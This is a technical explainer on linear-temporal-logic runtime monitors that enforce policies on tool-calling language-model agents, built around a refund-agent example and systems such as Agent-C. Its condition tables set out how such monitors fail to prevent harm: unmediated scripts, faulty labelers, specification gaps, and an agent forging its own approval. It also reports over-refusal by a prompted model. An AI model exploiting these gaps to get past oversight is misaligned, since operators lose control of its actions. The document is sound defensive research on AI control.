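# What formal guarantees a temporal-logic monitor can give for a language-model agent

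## The agent, the monitor and the example used throughout

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as that something never happens, or doesn't happen until something else has. A temporal-logic monitor is a program that follows a running system and checks, event by event, whether the run so far obeys rules written in that language. Since 2025 researchers have been attaching such monitors to language-model agents. An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, that ordinary software executes for the model. Some tools only look things up, but others cancel flights or pay out money, and those effects are hard to reverse. A monitor is appealing because it works the same way whether or not the model behaves well. Developers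 often describe the result as a formal guarantee, which it can be under certain conditions.

### One turn of the loop

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the loop into five steps. In Infer, the model receives all the text so far and produces an output. In Invoke, the surrounding software parses a tool call from that output and adds the call to the model's text. Execute runs the tool, which returns an output and may change a database or other stored state. Feedback turns the tool's output into text and appends it to the model's input, and the loop starts again. If the model's output contains no tool call, Terminate passes that output to the user as the answer.

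Of the five, only Execute changes the state of the tools. A model that has written "refund order 17" has only produced text. The money moves when software acts on that text, so a monitor must act before then to stop the refund.

The monitor in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks each proposed tool call before it runs. It adds the call and its arguments to the record of all the agent's earlier calls, and blocks the call if the longer record would break a rule. Kamath and colleagues intervene slightly earlier, while the model is still generating the call. With an open-weight model, their software can discard a tool name or a single argument and have the model generate it again. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models the software asks for a whole new call.

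An event is the monitor's record of one action or one result. A trace is the finite sequence of events in one run, and a prefix is the part of a trace up to some step. The specification is the set of formulas that the trace must satisfy.

### Detecting and enforcing

A monitor can use the same rules to detect violations or to prevent them. It detects violations when it runs over the log of a finished session. For example, it reports that the agent refunded order 17 without approval, but only after the customer has the money. If it runs before each call, it can enforce the rule by refusing a call that would break it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compile each rule once and use it for both purposes in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

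Enforcement was tested on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures that permit some requests and forbid others. Without the monitor or the procedure in its prompt, the model gemini-2.5-flash handled 32% of the forbidden requests correctly. Adding the monitor raised this to 98%, while success on permitted requests fell only from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedure in the prompt instead gave 94% on forbidden requests, but success on permitted ones fell to 64% because the model refused too much. A monitor that only detected violations would have left the result on forbidden requests at 32%.

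The monitor receives a call's arguments before the tool runs but receives the result only afterwards, so it can prevent a bad call but can only detect a bad result. He and colleagues check each result against what the tool is supposed to return and abort the run on a mismatch. Xiao and colleagues can withhold a result from the model, but they point out that this does not undo whatever the tool did to produce it.

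After a refusal, the agent also needs a way to continue. In Xiao and colleagues' system, the monitor removes the refused call from the trace, so that the trace holds only calls that ran, and the model receives an explanation. In an example from *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago, and the monitor returns the rule the booking would have broken ("Check the distance before any booking") and the call to make first. *MENTOR* reports that without such advice, agents often repeat the blocked call over and over.

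### The five operators

A rule is a formula over propositions. A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each event, such as "this event grants a refund for order 17". A component called the labeler determines which propositions are true. The labeler may be fixed code that reads the fields of a call, or a second language model, which Anand and colleagues use where a tool returns free text.

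Propositions combine through the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and through five temporal operators:

- **G p**, always: p is true at this event and at every later one.
- **F p**, eventually: p is true at this event or at some later one.
- **X p**, next: p is true at the next event.
- **p U q**, until: q is true now or later, and p is true at every event before that.
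- **p W q**, weak until: p is true at every event until q is true, and if q never comes, p is true to the end.

Weak until is shorthand for (p U q) ∨ G p. A formula applies at the first event of the trace unless an operator moves the point of evaluation.

The refund rules below don't use X, so this example comes from another paper. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank whose inlet valve should keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to reduce wear. With one step per second, the half of this rule that covers closing is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). It means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

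The same formula containing X can also express different rules in different specifications, depending on what counts as a position in the trace. Xiao and colleagues give each agent action one position and write the tool's result into the same record, so their X refers to the agent's next action. Here, results are separate events, so X after a call usually refers to that call's result.

### The refund agent

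The running example is a customer-service agent for a shop. It has five tools:

- `lookup_order` reads the record of an order.
- `request_approval` asks a supervisor to authorize a refund.
- `issue_refund` pays the customer.
- `send_receipt` emails a confirmation.
- `run_script` executes code that the model has written.

The shop has two rules, which apply to each order *o* separately:

1. ¬refund(o) W approved(o)
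2. G(refund(o) → F receipt(o))

In words: no refund for an order until someone has approved it, and after every refund, a receipt. Neither rule mentions `run_script`.

The first rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation is final after some finite prefix of the trace. Once the trace contains an unapproved refund, nothing the agent does later can repair the violation. The second rule is an obligation, meaning that it requires something to happen later in the run. While the run is still open, no prefix violates the rule permanently, because the receipt may still come, so it is not obvious what a monitor should report in the meantime.

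The propositions need exact definitions too. The proposition refund(o) is true at an event that records a call to `issue_refund` for order *o*, because the monitor must evaluate the call before it runs. Similarly, receipt(o) is true at a call to `send_receipt` for *o*. But approved(o) should be true only at a *result* of `request_approval` that grants the refund. If the call were enough, the agent could satisfy the rule by asking for approval and ignoring the answer. This is an easy mistake to make. Xiao and colleagues list a rule, "Refund only after a policy check", with almost the same formula as rule 1, but a call to the check is sufficient whatever it returns. A comparable airline rule from He and colleagues requires that an earlier check on the same reservation returned true.

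The refund policy uses W rather than U because U would require every run to contain an approval. The agent would then breach the policy if a customer only wanted to know where a parcel was, or if a supervisor refused to approve a refund. Under W, a run without an approval complies as long as it contains no refund.

The rule applies to each order separately, so an approval for order 17 does not count for order 18. In effect, the monitor runs one copy of the rule for every order that appears. Anand and colleagues likewise track each travel route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not count for a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

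### The first rule as an automaton

Standard methods turn any temporal formula over finite traces into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one event at a time. For rule 1 and a given order, three states are enough. The automaton starts in *waiting*.

| Current state | Event grants approval | Event is a refund call | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | waiting |
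| approved | approved | approved | approved |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Once the automaton enters *approved* or *violated*, it stays there. Rule 1 is a safety property because *violated* is permanent. After the automaton reaches *approved*, rule 1 places no further restriction on that order.

Now take two runs, both about order 17. The monitor in this table only watches.

| Event | Good run | State after | Bad run | State after |
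|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | call `lookup_order` | waiting | call `lookup_order` | waiting |
| 2 | result: delivered | waiting | result: delivered | waiting |
| 3 | call `request_approval` | waiting | call `request_approval` | waiting |
| 4 | result: granted | approved | result: under review | waiting |
| 5 | call `issue_refund` | approved | call `issue_refund` | violated |
| 6 | result: paid | approved | result: paid | violated |
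| 7 | call `send_receipt` | approved | | |

Every call in the bad run also occurs in the good one, and the two runs differ only in event 4. A filter that checks one call at a time, with no memory of earlier events, therefore cannot distinguish the two refunds.

An enforcing monitor would check event 5 against the automaton before the tool runs and refuse the call because it leads to *violated*. Event 6 then never happens. The trace stops at event 4 with the automaton still in *waiting*, and the agent can tell the customer that the request is under review.

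For each order, the monitor only has to remember the current state, so each check takes little computation however long the run becomes. Xiao and colleagues rewrite the remaining formula after each event instead of building the whole automaton, and they measured 0.16 milliseconds per call in one of their tests.

### Where the idea comes from

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic for the verification of computer programs in 1977. Verification in that tradition aims to prove that every possible execution of a program satisfies a formula, which requires a model of the program. Runtime verification, a field that took its name from a 2001 workshop, checks only the current execution and needs no such model. This is much of its appeal for language models, since nobody can prove very much about their possible outputs. Around the same time, Fred Schneider identified safety properties as what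 a monitor can enforce by halting a program at the first forbidden action. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents that follow packaged instructions, explicitly places itself in that line of work.

Shields brought the idea to machine learning. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces them back to the monitoring of programs and to the supervision of control software in engineering. Alshiekh and colleagues built theirs for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. They compute it in advance from the specification and a coarse model of the environment, so unlike the refund automaton, it also rules out actions that are harmless now but would let the environment force a violation later. In their example of a tank that holds 100 litres, the shield keeps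 the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in up to two litres a second. They prove that the shield keeps the run out of forbidden states unless the real environment first departs from the model.

The first defences for language-model agents were mostly rules about single calls, such as a ceiling on transfers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) puts AgentSpec, Progent and GuardAgent in this group, and notes that such rules inspect the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. One flag per order would be enough for rule 1. But a rule written in temporal logic has a fixed meaning and a general engine can check it, so nobody has to write new code for each policy. Kamath and colleagues published their system in December 2025, and the other agent monitors described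 here followed in 2026.

Kamath and colleagues raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and He and colleagues report 100% on 207 tasks with four models. He and colleagues define conformance as the calls and the trace satisfying the specification, so a monitor that refuses every violating call should reach 100% almost by construction. An agent that conforms can still do harm. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool outputs, and found that 82% of the attacks their monitor missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of those attacks did their damage in the agent's written reply, which a monitor on tool calls cannot block.

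Trace compliance means that the recorded, labelled trace satisfies the specification. Outcome safety means that the harm the specification is meant to prevent does not happen in the world.

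## State the guarantee with all its conditions

The guarantee for the refund agent has two layers. The first is a theorem about trace compliance, which a correct monitor is enough to establish. The second is about outcome safety and needs four further conditions, which nobody can confirm by reading the trace.

### Layer one: the trace obeys the rule

Let φ be a safety property that only a tool call can violate. Rule 1 is one, since a result can move its automaton to *approved* but never to *violated*. Layer one then reads:

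> If the monitor correctly determines, before each call, whether that call would make the trace violate φ, and if the calls it refuses do not run, then the recorded trace never violates φ.

The proof is by induction over the prefixes of the trace. The empty prefix does not violate φ, unless no run could satisfy φ. Suppose that the first *n* events do not violate φ. If event *n* + 1 is a result, it cannot violate φ, because only calls can. If it is a call, it ran, so the monitor did not refuse it, which means that the trace up to and including that call does not violate φ. In both cases the first *n* + 1 events do not violate φ, so by induction no prefix of the trace does.

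The restriction to calls is necessary because a monitor can detect a bad result but not prevent it. For example, the induction step would fail for a rule that no lookup may return a full card number.

The proof assumes nothing about the language model. The model's only role in the proof is to propose calls, and the induction step covers every call it could propose. The proof therefore holds even if the model follows an attacker's instructions or writes tool calls at random. *APPA* (2026), a monitor that tracks where an agent's data come from, uses the same reasoning. It treats the model as untrusted and claims its invariants "regardless of model behavior". Layer one does not guarantee usefulness, since a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it.

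The proof assumes that the software around the model is correct, which takes work to ensure. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a monitor whose core consists of functions with machine-checked proofs, but they still have to trust the Python code that translates the policy and passes the calls on. The boundary that keeps the agent from changing the policy exists only inside one Python process, and they note that it does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the refund agent's `run_script` executed its code in the same process as such a monitor, a script could rewrite the monitor, and even layer one would fail.

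The induction also takes events one at a time. An agent may propose two calls in parallel, and if the monitor checks both against the same prefix, neither check accounts for the other call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which proves theorems about defences against instructions hidden in an agent's inputs, therefore requires the software to present parallel calls to the monitor in some order.

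### Layer two: the harm does not happen

Say that the harm the shop wants to prevent is a refund that no supervisor authorized. Layer two states that the agent's actions never cause this harm, provided that layer one holds and four further conditions do too:

1. *Complete mediation.* Every relevant action passes the monitor before it takes effect.
2. *A sufficient action abstraction.* The events that the monitor records include every effect that matters to the harm. If an action pays a customer, its event shows a payment.
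3. *A correct labeler.* A proposition is true at an event exactly when the statement it stands for is true.
4. *No specification gap.* Every course of action that causes the harm violates the specification.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent causes an unauthorized refund. By complete mediation, the action that paid it went through the monitor first. The abstraction was sufficient, so the event records the payment, and the labeler gave the propositions their true values. Since the specification has no gap, the resulting trace violates it. Layer one rules out such a trace, so the agent did not cause an unauthorized refund.

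This argument covers only harms that safety properties can rule out, so it does not cover a missing receipt.

Each condition can fail while the other three hold. The table gives one run for each case, all with rule 1 as the specification.

| Condition that fails | What happens | Why the trace still complies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The shop has connected `run_script` directly to the agent, and a script pays the customer of order 17 | The trace contains no event for the script |
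| Action abstraction | The same script runs, but its call passes through the monitor | The event records only that a script ran, so refund(17) is false there |
| Labeler | The supervisor's reply is "approval pending"; the labeler searches for the word "approval" and marks approved(17) as true; the agent pays | The automaton reached *approved* before the refund |
| Specification | The supervisor approves one refund, and the agent calls `issue_refund` twice | After *approved*, rule 1 permits any number of refunds |

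In all four runs, the monitor evaluates rule 1 correctly and would have blocked any call that broke it. Layer one therefore holds, but the shop has still paid out money that nobody authorized.

Theorems about agent monitors have similar conditions, even when the monitor's rules concern the flow of data rather than the order of events. *PACE* (2026) has five conditions. One is complete mediation, which means that every relevant unsafe or state-changing effect passes through the monitor. Others require complete labels on protected and untrusted data, accurate descriptions of how the installed tools behave, and a monitor decision that is still current when the call goes out, since the world can change between the check and the execution.

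*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* lists seven assumptions. The one that bears directly on approvals is that the model cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, for example, is not a trusted source. If the refund agent can write to the queue that holds the supervisor's answers, it can produce its own approval, and approved(17) will be true at an event where no supervisor approved anything.

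Shivakumar and colleagues state that their monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. In their running example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice. An early version of the policy required only that outgoing data be public, so the agent could send Alice any public text, not just text from the report. They also make each approval valid for one exact call and use it up before the tool runs, which would close the gap in the last row of the table. But their monitor checks only that an approval exists, not whether the reviewer judged correctly. The refund monitor has the same limit. If the shop wants to prevent *undeserved* refunds as well as unauthorized ones, a supervisor who approves everything also leaves a specification gap.

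### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, has a formal guarantee detailed enough to compare with the two layers. It records one event per tool call, containing the tool's name, the arguments, the output, and some facts about the tools' stored state just before the call. The tools' developers supply small read-only functions that return these facts. One such function compares a proposed payment method with the one on the original order, so a rule can refer to the shop's database even if the conversation never mentioned the payment method.

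Developers write rules with five predicates: Before, After, Forall, Exists and Seq. In this language the first refund rule would be:

`Before(issue_refund(order=o1), True, f:request_approval(order=o2), o1 == o2 && output(f) == "granted")`

The last part requires that the earlier call was for the same order and returned "granted". `True` makes the rule apply to refund calls with any arguments. Rule 2 would use After in the same way.

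When the model proposes a call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the arguments have the right types.
2. It reads the facts about the tools' state that the rules for this tool mention.
3. It appends the call and these facts to the trace. The output is still open, because the tool has not run.
4. It translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true.
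5. If Z3 answers "satisfiable", the call runs. After any other answer, Agent-C discards the call and lets the model try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. When those run out, it calls a dummy tool that has no effect except to put an error message into the model's text.

The solver needs a definition of compliance for an unfinished run. Kamath and colleagues write ⟦τ⟧ for the formula that describes the trace τ, and ⟦Ψ⟧ for the translated specification. They call τ compliant if the implication ⟦τ⟧ ⇒ ¬⟦Ψ⟧ is not valid. Equivalently, ⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable, which means that at least one finished run begins with τ and satisfies the specification. Requiring *every* continuation to satisfy it would be far too strict, since there is nearly always some way to break a rule later.

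For rule 1, this definition gives the same verdicts as the automaton. A trace with an unapproved refund has no compliant continuation, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". For rule 2, the definition is much weaker. A trace in which the agent has just paid order 17 is compliant because a receipt could still follow, and the solver has no information on whether the agent will send one.

The solver might also fail to reach an answer, because formulas with quantifiers, strings and arithmetic can be hard to solve and Agent-C gives Z3 only two minutes. Agent-C treats a timeout like a violation and does not run the call, so a slow solver blocks some legitimate calls but lets no violation through. *VIGIL* makes the problem easier by checking safety properties only on the recorded trace, which is finite, so its formulas need no quantifiers.

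### What its two theorems cover

Theorem 2 in the paper is the induction step from layer one. If the trace is compliant and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call appended is compliant too.

Theorem 3 covers whole runs. When the model writes a final answer instead of proposing another call, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the trace could end there. If it could, Agent-C appends a special event, End_safe, and delivers the answer. The theorem guarantees that every run that ends in End_safe is compliant. Because nothing can follow End_safe, the finished trace satisfies the specification, including its obligations.

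If the trace could not end there, Agent-C appends End_error and returns no answer to the user. Theorem 3 does not cover these runs. Suppose the refund agent pays order 17 and then tries to close the conversation without a receipt. The run ends in End_error and Agent-C does not undo the payment, so the customer has the money but no receipt. Rule 1 still holds in such a run, because Agent-C checked the refund call before the call ran.

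Theorem 3 also holds for a system in which no run ever reaches End_safe. Contradictory rules produce such a system because even the empty trace has no compliant continuation, so the solver rejects every call and every attempt to finish.

The proof in Appendix B is an induction over the steps of the agent's loop. The model appears in only one case, as the source of the proposals that Agent-C checks. Most of the other cases are immediate, but Execute needs an argument because the solver accepts the call before the tool returns its output, which is then added to the trace. According to Appendix B, adding the output preserves compliance because a specification can refer only to outputs from earlier steps.

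For rule 1 that is right, since an agent can always comply with rule 1 by making no further calls. But the argument does not work for every specification that the language allows. Take a shop that sends receipts in advance and has these rules:

- A refund must follow every receipt.
- No refund may come before an approval for that order.
- The agent may request approval only once per order.

The agent sends the receipt for order 17 and then proposes to request approval. Before the supervisor answers, a compliant continuation exists in which the supervisor agrees and the agent pays, so the monitor allows the request. The supervisor then refuses. The rules now both require and forbid a refund, so no continuation is compliant.

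Theorem 3 still holds in this example, and the proof is shorter than the one in Appendix B. The solver's final check covers the whole trace with all its outputs, so a run that passes it satisfies the specification. Each prefix of that run also had at least one compliant continuation, the one that took place. Appendix B's stronger statement, that a run stays compliant as long as it has not ended in an error, is false for such specifications. Anyone who relies on Agent-C should therefore cite Theorem 3 for obligations and count how many runs end in End_error.

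Both theorems are layer-one results. Part of layer two also holds by definition in the formal model, because only the Execute step changes the tools' state. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process modifies this state and that it is globally consistent, so mediation is complete within the model. But in a real shop, employees, other agents and overnight jobs write to the same database. If one of them changes an order after Agent-C has read it and before the tool runs, the trace records a fact that is no longer true.

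### What 100% conformance confirms

The experiments use τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and each domain has a policy document and a simulated database. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks per domain, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. In one, the customer asks for a PayPal refund on an order paid for by credit card. In others, the customer tries to cancel or change a stranger's booking. The researchers wrote the policies as Agent-C rules and ran each setting three times. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent conformed to the policy.

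| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5 alone | Either model with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 115 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Airline, ordinary | 50 | 70.0% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Retail, adversarial | 17 | 23.5% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Airline, adversarial | 17 | 47.1% | 78.4% | 100% |

Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised average conformance from baselines of 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. It also raised utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while conforming. The December 2025 abstract reports that utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In a later abstract for the ICLR conference, Kamath and colleagues give 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The later figures are preferable because they match the paper's detailed results when each domain is weighted by its number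 of tasks. Both versions show a gain of three to five percentage points.

The researchers measured conformance on the finished trace. A monitor that refuses every violating call reaches 100% on this measure almost by construction, so a lower score would have meant a bug. The result confirms that the parser, the translation into logic and the solver worked together as intended over several hundred conversations. That is useful to know about new software, but it isn't evidence that the rules were the right ones or that the trace captured everything that mattered. The same circularity can arise in any system that enforces and scores with the same rules, which *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) allows.

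The benchmark meets most of the four further conditions. Its tools are functions in a simulation, so there is no script tool and no second route to the database. The labels come mostly from exact fields and database lookups, but the customer's consent enters the trace when the model itself calls a tool to record it.

One of the paper's experiments shows how little the score depends on the content of the rules. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text, then tested them with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the ordinary retail tasks. Conformance was 100% and utility was 42.11%, the same as with the handwritten rules. The handwritten rule for reading a customer's profile requires that the profile belong to the customer the agent has identified. But Claude's version, as printed in the paper, requires only that the agent has identified *some* customer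 by email, so an agent could identify one person, read another person's profile and still conform. The researchers call both versions correct.

The policy documents also contain requirements that no rule about tool calls can cover. For example, the retail agent must not make up information or give subjective recommendations, both of which would happen in its written replies.

The paper defines harm in two ways, and only one would make the reported 0% harm on the adversarial tasks separate evidence about outcomes. Its list of metrics counts a task as harmful only if the agent broke the policy and completed the forbidden goal, so 100% conformance automatically makes harm 0%. Elsewhere the paper defines harm by a handwritten list of malicious calls for each task, without mentioning the policy. If the researchers scored it that way, the result does show that the rules cover these 34 attacks.

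### The case for the result

Agent-C's 100% conformance is not trivial, because the alternatives Kamath and colleagues tested did not reach it reliably. The usual way to make an agent follow a policy is to put the policy in its prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund policy in its prompt and still tried to send the refund to the PayPal account. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies in the language of AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based monitor. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance, and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as the judge, reached 77%. A monitor guarantees 100% conformance by construction only if its language can express the policy and its checks are sound. Agent-C met these conditions in large part because it had access to the tools' state. AgentSpec let an agent authenticate one customer and then read another customer's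 order, because nothing compared the authenticated customer with the order's owner.

The gain in utility is the more informative finding, since no theorem predicts it and refusing calls could have made the agents less useful. A task counts toward utility only if the agent conforms to the policy, so a refusal that leads the model to a permitted call can turn a failed task into a success. With Qwen3-32B, the share of ordinary retail tasks completed within the policy rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar effect on a benchmark that scores the final state of the database, where blocking a forbidden call raised task success if that call would have corrupted the data beyond repair. On the ordinary airline tasks, however, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. The checks also take time. An average ordinary task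 with that model took 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without a monitor.

The guarantee also holds when the model changes. Without a monitor, Qwen3-8B conformed on 23% of the ordinary retail tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 93%. With Agent-C, both conformed on all of them. A shop that replaces its model has to measure usefulness again, but it does not have to prove layer one again.

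## Choose rules that can be enforced on a run that ends

Layer one covers rule 1 but not rule 2, because no single call by the agent permanently violates rule 2. A better monitor would not change this. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends mostly on the rule's form and on which events the monitor can block, so it helps to settle both before writing formulas.

### Monitors that can only halt a run

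In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if its only power is to terminate a program that is about to break the policy. Such a monitor observes a single execution, so the policy must judge each execution without comparing it to others. The monitor has no information about later steps, and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot accept a beginning that breaks the policy, even if a later step could make up for it. It also has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Every policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

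One of his examples is close to the refund shop. A customer pays, and the seller owes a service. A monitor can enforce the rule that after the payment the seller does nothing except deliver the service. It cannot enforce the rule that payment guarantees service, because the seller can simply stop. The corresponding enforceable rule for the refund agent is:

G(refund(o) → (¬other(o) W receipt(o)))

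Here other(o) is true at every call except `issue_refund` and `send_receipt` for order *o*. Under this rule, an agent that has issued a refund for order *o* cannot move on to other calls until it calls `send_receipt` for that order, but it can still end the conversation.

Enforcing a stricter safety property in place of rule 2 would not help, because it would have to forbid refunds altogether. Schneider notes that a monitor for a strict policy also enforces every policy that the strict one implies, though it may stop harmless runs. But any safety property that allows a refund also allows the run that stops right after the refund, with no receipt sent, so it does not imply rule 2. The shop can get around this with a single tool that both pays the refund and sends the receipt. The agent then cannot stop between the two, but the receipt depends on that tool's code rather than on the monitor.

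Agent monitors usually refuse a call and let the agent try something else rather than end the run. Schneider also considered this variant, and found that a monitor that can choose between notifying the program and halting it can enforce the same policies as one that always halts. A monitor that can only notify can enforce fewer, because under some policies a run can reach a point with no acceptable next step. An agent monitor therefore needs to be able to end a session as well as refuse calls.

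### Monitors that can edit a run

Later theory let monitors suppress an action while the run continues and insert new actions. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes such a monitor as an intermediary that transforms incorrect executions into correct ones. Monitors that can both suppress and insert actions, known as edit automata, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, including rule 2. For example, if the agent tries to end the session after a refund without a receipt, the monitor can call `send_receipt` itself. Alternatively, it can hold back the refund until the agent proposes the receipt, then run both calls.

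Each method has a practical obstacle. If the monitor holds back the refund, the agent gets no result from it, so an agent that waits for "paid" before proposing a receipt will never propose one. To insert a receipt, the monitor needs access to the email service and the correct arguments, such as the amount the shop paid. The theory of edit automata assumes that monitors can suppress or insert any action, so its results are an upper bound on what a monitor can enforce in a real system.

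Cassar gives two standard requirements for such monitors. A monitor is sound if it always enforces the rule, and transparent if it intervenes only when necessary. But when the rule is an obligation, a claim of soundness is worth little until one has checked the definition. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021) calls a monitor sound if its output can always be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Any output can be continued to satisfy rule 2, so a monitor that passes on every event unchanged is sound for rule 2 by this definition. It is also transparent, although it does nothing about missing receipts.

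### Events that a monitor can only observe

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be kept waiting for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation can't be undone, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program.

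Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into an exact criterion. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. Two of their policies show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this. It observes the failure and the clock, and it blocks logins until enough time has passed.
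- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first. A monitor cannot enforce this. After a request and three clock ticks the run still complies, and the fourth tick breaks the rule.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. The empty run must comply. A program must be able to decide which finite runs still have a compliant continuation. And every violating run must have a prefix that ends in a controllable event and that no continuation can make compliant. Software can check these conditions in advance for policies written in temporal logic, although the computation required grows steeply with the length of the formula in the worst case.

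For a language-model agent, the calls that pass through the monitor are controllable, while tool results, customer messages, clock ticks and other programs' actions are only observable. A monitor can enforce "no refund after the supervisor withdraws approval", because only a refund call can break that rule, but it cannot enforce "the supervisor does not withdraw approval after the refund", because the supervisor's action would break that one.

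The earlier rule that no lookup may return a full card number is also unenforceable, because the violation occurs in the lookup's result. If `lookup_order` had an option to hide card numbers, the shop could instead require that option in every call. That rule would be enforceable, but it would protect the card numbers only if the option worked.

Sorting the propositions in a rule is a simple way to find such problems. Anand and colleagues divide propositions into action propositions, which the monitor can evaluate using the proposed call and the earlier trace, and observation propositions, which also depend on the call's own result. In rule 1, refund(o) is an action proposition and approved(o) an observation proposition. The rule is still enforceable because only the refund can break it.

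### Verdicts on finished and unfinished runs

Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, but an agent's session ends. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described LTLf, a version for finite traces. Its operators mean the same as in Pnueli's logic, but nothing comes after the last event. The agent monitors by Xiao and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues both use LTLf.

Some formulas change meaning on a finite trace. X p is false at the last event whatever p is, so no finite trace satisfies G X p. On an infinite run, G F p means that p is true infinitely often, but on a finite trace it means only that p is true at the last event.

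For a completed trace, LTLf gives every rule a plain yes or no. A monitor also needs verdicts on prefixes, and runtime verification uses four:

- *Permanently true*: the prefix satisfies the rule, and so does every continuation.
- *Permanently false*: the prefix violates the rule, and so does every continuation.
- *Currently true*: the prefix would satisfy the rule if the run ended now, but some continuation would violate it.
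- *Currently false*: the prefix would violate the rule if the run ended now, but some continuation would satisfy it.

The next table applies both refund rules to a five-event run about order 17.

| Event | Rule 1 (approval first) | Rule 2 (receipt after) | If the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. call `request_approval` | currently true | currently true | both rules hold |
| 2. result: granted | permanently true | currently true | both rules hold |
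| 3. call `issue_refund` | permanently true | currently false | rule 2 fails |
| 4. result: paid | permanently true | currently false | rule 2 fails |
| 5. call `send_receipt` | permanently true | currently true | both rules hold |

If the run stops after event 4, it violates rule 2, although the verdict was never permanently false during the run. Rule 2 cannot become permanently false during any run, because a receipt could still follow. It cannot become permanently true either, because another refund could follow without a receipt. The verdict can only switch between currently true and currently false until the session ends, so a monitor that waits for a permanent violation before it acts will never act on rule 2.

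### Contracts and the two uses of a rule

ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, builds on the four verdicts but reports only three values. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. During a run, a contract has one of these values:

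- IDLE, if the assumption is permanently false.
- FAIL, if the guarantee is permanently false and the assumption is not.
- ACTIVE in all other cases.

The division helps an operator see whether the agent or its environment caused a problem. But ACTIVE covers both "currently true" and "currently false". A contract for rule 2 is ACTIVE after the refund and still ACTIVE after the receipt, so an operator cannot tell from the value alone whether a customer is waiting. When the session ends, ContrAgent evaluates the completed trace and marks the contract FAIL if the assumption held and the guarantee did not.

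As a result, a live monitor and a later audit of the log can give different verdicts. Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which they agree. If the guarantee is a safety property and the completed trace satisfies the assumption, the final value is FAIL exactly when the value was FAIL at some prefix. This holds because a trace that violates a safety property has a prefix at which the guarantee is already permanently false. The assumption cannot be permanently false at that prefix, since the whole trace satisfies it. Conversely, if the guarantee is permanently false at a prefix, it is false on every trace that begins with that prefix.

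The run that stops after event 4 shows why the proposition excludes obligations. With no assumption on the environment, the contract for rule 2 is ACTIVE at all four prefixes and becomes FAIL only when the run ends. A developer who tests obligations on recorded logs and finds violations therefore cannot conclude that the live monitor would have prevented them.

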